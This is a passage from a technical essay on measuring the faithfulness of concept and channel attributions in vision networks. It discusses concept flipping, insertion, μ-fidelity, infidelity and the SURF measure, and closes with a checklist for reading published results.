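In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder into a layer and let the rest of the network use only its output. The rebuilt activations are then part of the model being explained, so there is no error to add back to recover the original ones. This change to the model lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

The networks are also B-cos networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input and adds no constant. For any one image, we can therefore multiply the matrices of all later layers together and write the logit as an exact sum of concept contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer.

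Contributions that sum exactly to the output don't necessarily predict exactly what happens when we remove a concept. The matrices depend on the input, so removing a concept changes the matrices and therefore the other concepts' contributions. The scores in the four-channel example also added up to the output, but they didn't match two of the drops. We therefore still need to test FaCT's contributions by deletion.

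In that test, removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the top logit much faster than removing them in order of gradient or Sobol index, especially in earlier layers. The concepts are shared between classes, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could also track the model's overall accuracy, which also fell faster.

At the second of four blocks, accuracy collapsed after the researchers removed only a few concepts. They take this as a sign that the contributions are faithful, but they also found that these few concepts contribute to every decision. Their autoencoders have no constant term, and they note that some features may act as averages that are active nearly everywhere. Setting such a feature to zero could be like deleting a constant that the later layers rely on. The network would then fail whatever the image shows, and we would learn little about the evidence for a class. Replacing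 these features with their mean values would be a better test.

They ran a different check, repeating the experiment with the always-present concepts left in place. The contributions still did clearly better than the other scores. This result is stronger evidence than the collapse, because damage from removing those concepts can't explain it.

### Starting from named concepts

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, start with thousands of phrases, such as "has feathers", that a language model generated from class names. They give each phrase a direction in CLIP's embedding space and adjust the directions so that the new outputs resemble CLIP's own. An image's score for a concept is its embedding multiplied by the concept's direction, and a class name gets a score in the same way. The output for a class is

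Σⱼ (image's score for concept j) × (class name's score for concept j).

Removing a concept lowers this output by exactly its term in the sum, so ranking the concepts by their terms is optimal in both flipping and insertion. The explanation is faithful by construction, as Ozdemir and colleagues say, but only to the new sum. How well it explains CLIP depends on how closely the two models agree.

The comparison used the harmonic mean of the models' accuracy on classes used to fit the directions and on classes left out. On CIFAR-100, the new model scored 40.3 per cent and CLIP scored 40.8. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the gap was larger, with the new model at 48.1 per cent and CLIP at 53.0. Two models can also have similar accuracy without giving similar outputs for each image.

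On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, putting 100 times more weight on matching CLIP's outputs raised the score from 68.2 to 69.2 per cent, almost level with CLIP's 69.3. But it also made the concepts less sensible, with unrelated ones appearing among the highest-scored.

A flipping test also can't show whether a concept's name fits the image. One of the top concepts for a picture of the sea was "a hammock", although the picture had no hammock in it. Removing that concept would lower the output for "sea" by exactly the predicted amount, but the explanation would still mislead anyone who read it as a description of the picture.

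### Similar names, different tests

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), a 2023 method that treats a group of directions as one concept, has a test also called concept flipping. The test assigns regions of the image to concepts and removes those regions. This is closer to pixel flipping, so the result depends on what fills the removed regions. A region may also contain evidence for several concepts, which the test removes together. The test's scores aren't comparable with those from zeroing channels or coefficients.

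Visual-TCAV, another concept-based method, produces insertion and deletion curves by gradually fading a single concept in or out, so the insertion path is the deletion path in reverse. If the output is 2 without the concept, 5 at half strength and 6 at full strength, insertion gives 2, 5, 6 and deletion gives 6, 5, 2. The two curves therefore always agree, which isn't guaranteed when we flip and insert many concepts in descending order.

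## How to judge a reported faithfulness score

If a paper reports that its scoring method has the best flipping and insertion scores on some network, that is good evidence that the method puts the channels in a sensible order, at least for this way of removing them. Neither test checks other claims that readers may take the scores to support, such as that one channel provided 60 per cent of the evidence, or that the network relied on the horse's mane.

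### Right order, wrong sizes

Both tests use the attribution scores only to sort the channels. Two methods that give the same order therefore get identical curves, however much their scores differ. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) calls such measures value-agnostic.

Take three channels that add 6, 3 and 1 to the logit, whatever else is on, and three methods that score them differently:

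| Method | Scores | AOC and AUC | μ-fidelity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3, 1 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 9, 0.9, 0.1 | 6.67 | 0.95 | 4.74 |
| C | 60, 30, 10 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 1,242 |

All three have the same flipping curve of 10, 4, 1, 0. But B attributes 90 per cent of the output to the first channel, which contributes only 60 per cent, and C overstates every contribution tenfold.

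The last two columns use the sizes of the scores. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the measure that later papers call μ-fidelity. Applied to channels, it removes random sets S, all of the same size, and correlates the sum of the removed channels' scores with the drop in output:

μ = corr( Σᵢ Rᵢ over the channels in S, f(x) − f(x without S) ).

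In the table, each set contains one channel. B has a slightly lower correlation than A because its scores are not proportional to the drops. C has the same correlation as A because multiplying scores by a constant factor does not change a correlation.

When all the sets are the same size, adding a constant to every score also leaves the correlation unchanged. This is why Fel and colleagues could prove that gradient times coefficient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the best possible μ-fidelity in the penultimate layer. In the earlier example with contributions of 4, 3 and −5, the RISE scores were 3, 2.5 and −1.5, each 1 more than half the corresponding contribution.

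Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, detects C's error. It is the average squared difference between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change. It suits scores meant to be in logits, while μ-fidelity suits scores meant only as proportions.

μ-fidelity has a practical weakness. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because we can sample only some of the possible sets. A layer of 512 channels has about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of ten. If we sample 1,000 of them, each channel is off in only about 20, so the estimate for the few channels at the top of the ranking rests on little data.

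The objection about sizes doesn't apply to the many explanations that just list the top few channels, because they use only the order. But papers often use the sizes as well. The segmentation and detection study counted how many channels make up 80 per cent of the total score. In the example, that takes two channels for A and one for B, and we can't tell from their identical flipping curves which count is right.

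### Right channels, wrong names

Switching off channel 361 has the same effect whether we call it "watermark" or "whiskers", so we could shuffle all the names in an explanation without changing the flipping or insertion curve.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) measures faithfulness by how much the output changes when we disturb the hidden activations, and separately measures readability by how well people can understand the concept. But a readable concept can still have the wrong name. For example, people could easily name a channel "dog" when it responds to grass, if most of its example images show dogs on lawns.

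People act on channel names, so the names are worth checking too, even though they aren't part of the attribution and a researcher adds them afterwards. An engineer who reads that a detector finds frisbees partly by "dog" might collect frisbee pictures without dogs, which won't help much if the channel responds to grass.

The name therefore needs a separate test, on images that weren't used to choose it. These should include images of the dog without the lawn, images of the lawn without the dog, and images in which the channel is only moderately active. Names often come from a channel's strongest responses (Bau and colleagues used the top 1 per cent), but the prediction we are explaining may depend on a much weaker response.

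### Scores built from the same intervention

Suppose we score each channel by occlusion, switching it off alone and measuring how much the output drops. If the flipping test uses the same replacement value as the score, no other ranking can do better at the first step, because the top channel is the one whose removal lowers the output most. Zhou and Shah state the equivalent result for text, where no method can beat occlusion on a test that removes only the top word, or on one that compares the ranking with the effect of removing each word separately.

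The advantage may not last beyond the first step. Zhou and Shah also removed words cumulatively from sentences, 19 words long on average, and measured the average drop in a sentiment classifier's probability:

| Words ranked by | Average drop |
|---|---|
| search for the best order | 0.740 |
| LIME | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.612 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 |
| occlusion | 0.509 |
| gradient | 0.327 |
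| random | 0.218 |

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both remove words in combination, so they can detect substitutes that occlusion misses. Similarly, in the four-channel example, removing each channel alone gives drops of 2, 3, 0 and −4, which leads to the order 2, 1, 3, 4 and an AOC of 5.625, while the Shapley order reaches 6.625.

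The top row uses a beam search to look directly for the order with the best removal and insertion scores. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality would use another method. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) likewise searches for the features that do best on such measures. The search might find quirks of the network instead of what the network relies on. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence of this, and their search also did well on average on several other measures. But a layer with 512 channels has far more odd combinations for a search to find than a sentence with 19 words.

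Whether a flipping test is circular depends on the claim. Flipping directly tests the claim that switching off these channels will lower the "horse" logit, and a score built from removals is a good way to predict their effect. But if a method wins on the intervention it was built from, that is weak evidence that it describes the network's computation better than another method does. Zhou and Shah point out that for any method we can invent a measure on which it ranks first, such as closeness to its own scores. A win therefore matters only if we have an independent reason to care about the measure.

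Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model leaves open which comparisons to make, what counts as a good result in each, and how to combine them. They think these choices should be justified by how people will use the explanation. For example, zeroing channels is directly relevant to pruning a network, while changing the picture is more relevant to finding out whether a detector will fail on frisbee pictures without dogs.

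A useful check is to test the ranking with an intervention that neither method used, such as another replacement value or random groups of channels. This matters less for LRP and the gradient methods, because they don't remove anything. Zero replacement may still favour gradient times activation a little, since that score approximates the effect of setting a channel to zero.

Comparisons between networks are also unreliable if someone can change a network to suit the test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to manipulate a text model's confidence so that its removal scores improve while its predictions and explanations stay the same.

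### Kumar and Ahuja's case against deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (CVPR 2026) go further and argue that deletion tests don't properly measure faithfulness. They study methods that, like CRAFT, find directions in a layer and score how important each one is for each class. They observe that each new method came with its own faithfulness measure and that nobody had compared the measures.

The two main objections to deletion are that there is no agreed way to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that deletion can produce activations unlike those of any real image, for which the network's output may mean little.

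An appendix from an earlier version of the paper supports the first objection with a small experiment. Kumar and Ahuja found 12 concepts for the class "face" in a ResNet-50 and deleted them from one photograph in a fixed order, changing only the method of deletion. For concepts from k-means, setting the activations to zero made the probability of "face" fall fastest, and replacing them with an average made it fall more slowly. For NMF and PCA, two ways of deleting a direction also gave clearly different areas under the probability curve. The same explanation could therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on the deletion method, although one photograph can't show how often this happens.

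"Concept Flipping and Concept Insertion" addresses the second objection by deleting ten concepts one by one from all the test images and running a detector for unusual activations. With k-means and NMF, the detector flagged a larger share of images as more concepts were deleted, though for NMF the large increase began only after the seventh deletion. With PCA, it flagged no images, because PCA reconstruction always adds the average activations back in. The detector also classed a layer of all zeros as normal, even though a photograph is unlikely to produce one, so its results are only a rough guide.

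### The SURF measure

Kumar and Ahuja propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which deletes nothing. It predicts the logit of class c with a simple sum,

ŷ_c = Σₖ α_cₖ · u_cₖ(x),

where u_cₖ(x) is the amount of concept k in the image and α_cₖ is the concept's importance for the class. The importance is the same for every image. They want a sum this simple because a person who reads the explanation has to connect the concepts to the prediction in much the same way.

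They compare these predictions with the network's real outputs for all classes, using two error measures. One is the mean absolute difference between the logits. The other is half the sum of absolute differences between the class probabilities, so an error of 0.2 means we would have to move 20 per cent of the predicted probability between classes to match the network.

To check the measure, they started with a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the network's last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally made the concepts random too. A good measure should get worse each time. They compared SURF with the measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP:

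- ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and doesn't use the importances. It gave a perfect score even when these were random.
- ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. In one version, the result matched the original network's top class for 9.0 per cent of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6 per cent with the fully random one.
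- SURF had no error with the perfect explanation and a probability error of 0.862 with random importances. The paper reports that only SURF passed the whole check.

SURF's perfect score at the start is guaranteed because its sum has the same form as the layer that supplied the weights. Its result with random importances is more informative. The sum was still highest for the network's top class in 97.5 per cent of images, but its rank correlation with the network's outputs was only 0.13, which a measure based only on the top class would have missed. Flipping has a similar limitation if we record only one logit, but we can save the logits of all classes in the same runs.

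Kumar and Ahuja left deletion tests out of this comparison because they consider them unreliable, so the check doesn't show that deletion tests would fail. They would probably pass the first step. Fel and colleagues proved that the correct order gives the best possible deletion curve in this layer, so random importances could at best match that curve and would usually do worse. The second step is less certain, because changing the concepts also changes how much each deletion removes.

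Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many visually convincing concept explanations aren't faithful. The earlier version of their paper gives figures for a ResNet-50 trained further on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. They removed the network's final averaging over positions and used 49 concepts per class. The table shows the probability error, where lower is better:

| Concepts from | Original importances | Refitted importances | Refitted importances and positions |
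|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.120 | 0.534 | 0.203 |
| PCA | 0.879 | 0.216 | 0.055 |
| NMF | 0.933 | 0.303 | 0.097 |
| CRAFT | 0.799 | 0.420 | 0.203 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.870 | 0.631 | 0.426 |
| fitting to the network's outputs | – | 0.123 | 0.023 |

The errors in the first column are weaker evidence against the methods than they look. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which have no sign, so we shouldn't expect them to work as weights in a sum of logits. K-means, PCA and NMF had no importances of their own, so every concept got the same one. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that methods built for other purposes may fail without changes, which is why they refitted the importances. The second column is fairer, and CRAFT's error of 0.420 is still large. K-means got worse on this measure because the refitting minimised the error in the logits instead, and that error did fall sharply.

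Matching the network's outputs on familiar images also doesn't prove that an explanation uses the same evidence as the network. If horses and hurdles nearly always appear together, a sum based on hurdles can predict the "horse" logit well even if the network ignores hurdles. A good match can also carry over badly to other images. In the paper, the NMF concepts with refitted importances and positions matched the network's top class for 96.7 per cent of the Caltech-101 test images, but only 71.2 per cent of those from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes.

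### How far the objection reaches channel flipping

The first objection is much weaker for channels than for directions. Suppose the activations are (5, 2), made up of two concepts with directions (2, 1) and (1, 0) and coefficients 2 and 1. We can delete the first concept in two ways. Setting its coefficient to zero leaves (1, 0), which still points partly in the deleted direction. Removing everything in that direction leaves (0.2, −0.4), which takes away most of the second concept and creates a negative activation that no ReLU can produce. Channels are at right angles to each other, so both methods turn (5, 2) into (0, 2) when we delete the first channel. We still have to choose a value to replace the channel's activation, but we can report it and try others.

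The second objection applies in full, because a layer with hundreds of zeroed channels is as artificial as one with deleted directions. A random control and a second replacement value reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Kumar and Ahuja reject the argument that deletion may still rank methods correctly even if its scores mean little. They think we should be able to judge one explanation without comparing it with others, which is a fair criticism of raw areas, though less so of areas normalised by the worst and best possible orders. They also warn that people can design explanations to exploit a particular way of deleting. That is a good reason to distrust rankings that come from a search, but a weaker reason to distrust LRP or gradients, which nobody fitted to the flipping test.

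SURF can't replace channel flipping in most layers because it covers only the final linear layer, where gradient times activation already gives each channel's exact contribution. In earlier layers, scores can add up to the output and still mispredict the effect of removing a channel, as in the four-channel example.

### A checklist for published results

Most mistakes in reading these scores come from details that a paper leaves out, such as the replacement value. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls this value an important parameter of any such measure because it significantly affects the result.

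The same paper uses flipping to test whether the features an explanation marks as important really matter, and insertion to test whether those it marks as unimportant really don't. A single curve can't show both. Insertion suits the second test because it leaves the low-ranked channels off the longest.

The shape of the curves can matter as well as the areas. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* links the fast early fall of the Integrated Gradients curve to adversarial examples (small changes that fool a network) and notes that occlusion and LRP avoided them. A fast early fall can therefore come from a weakness of the network.

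The last column of the checklist applies it to the 2023 comparison of four segmentation and detection networks by Dreyer and colleagues.

| Detail to look for | Wrong conclusion if it is missing | The 2023 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| layer and hook position | The scores are bad, when in fact a shortcut bypassed the layer or a later normalisation turned the zeros into other values. | about 20 layers per network; unclear whether the tests ran on merged networks |
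| replacement value | The removed channels carried the evidence, when in fact the new values did the damage. | zero |
| output measured | The horse kept its evidence, when in fact the curve switched to a second horse or a smaller mask. | class logit of one box, or mean logit over a mask |
| random control | Any falling curve shows a good ranking. | on the curves, but not in the table of scores |
| both curves | The winner on flipping is more faithful, when in fact the methods only treat substitutes differently. | scores for both tests |
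| normalisation | Explanations are better for the network with the larger areas, or one method is better in most layers, when in fact a few large layers decided the result. | raw areas, plain mean over layers |
| uncertainty | A lead of 0.03 is real. | standard errors on the curves, but not in the table of scores |
| number of images | The result holds for the whole data set, when in fact it comes from many boxes in a few photographs. | 100 predictions per network |
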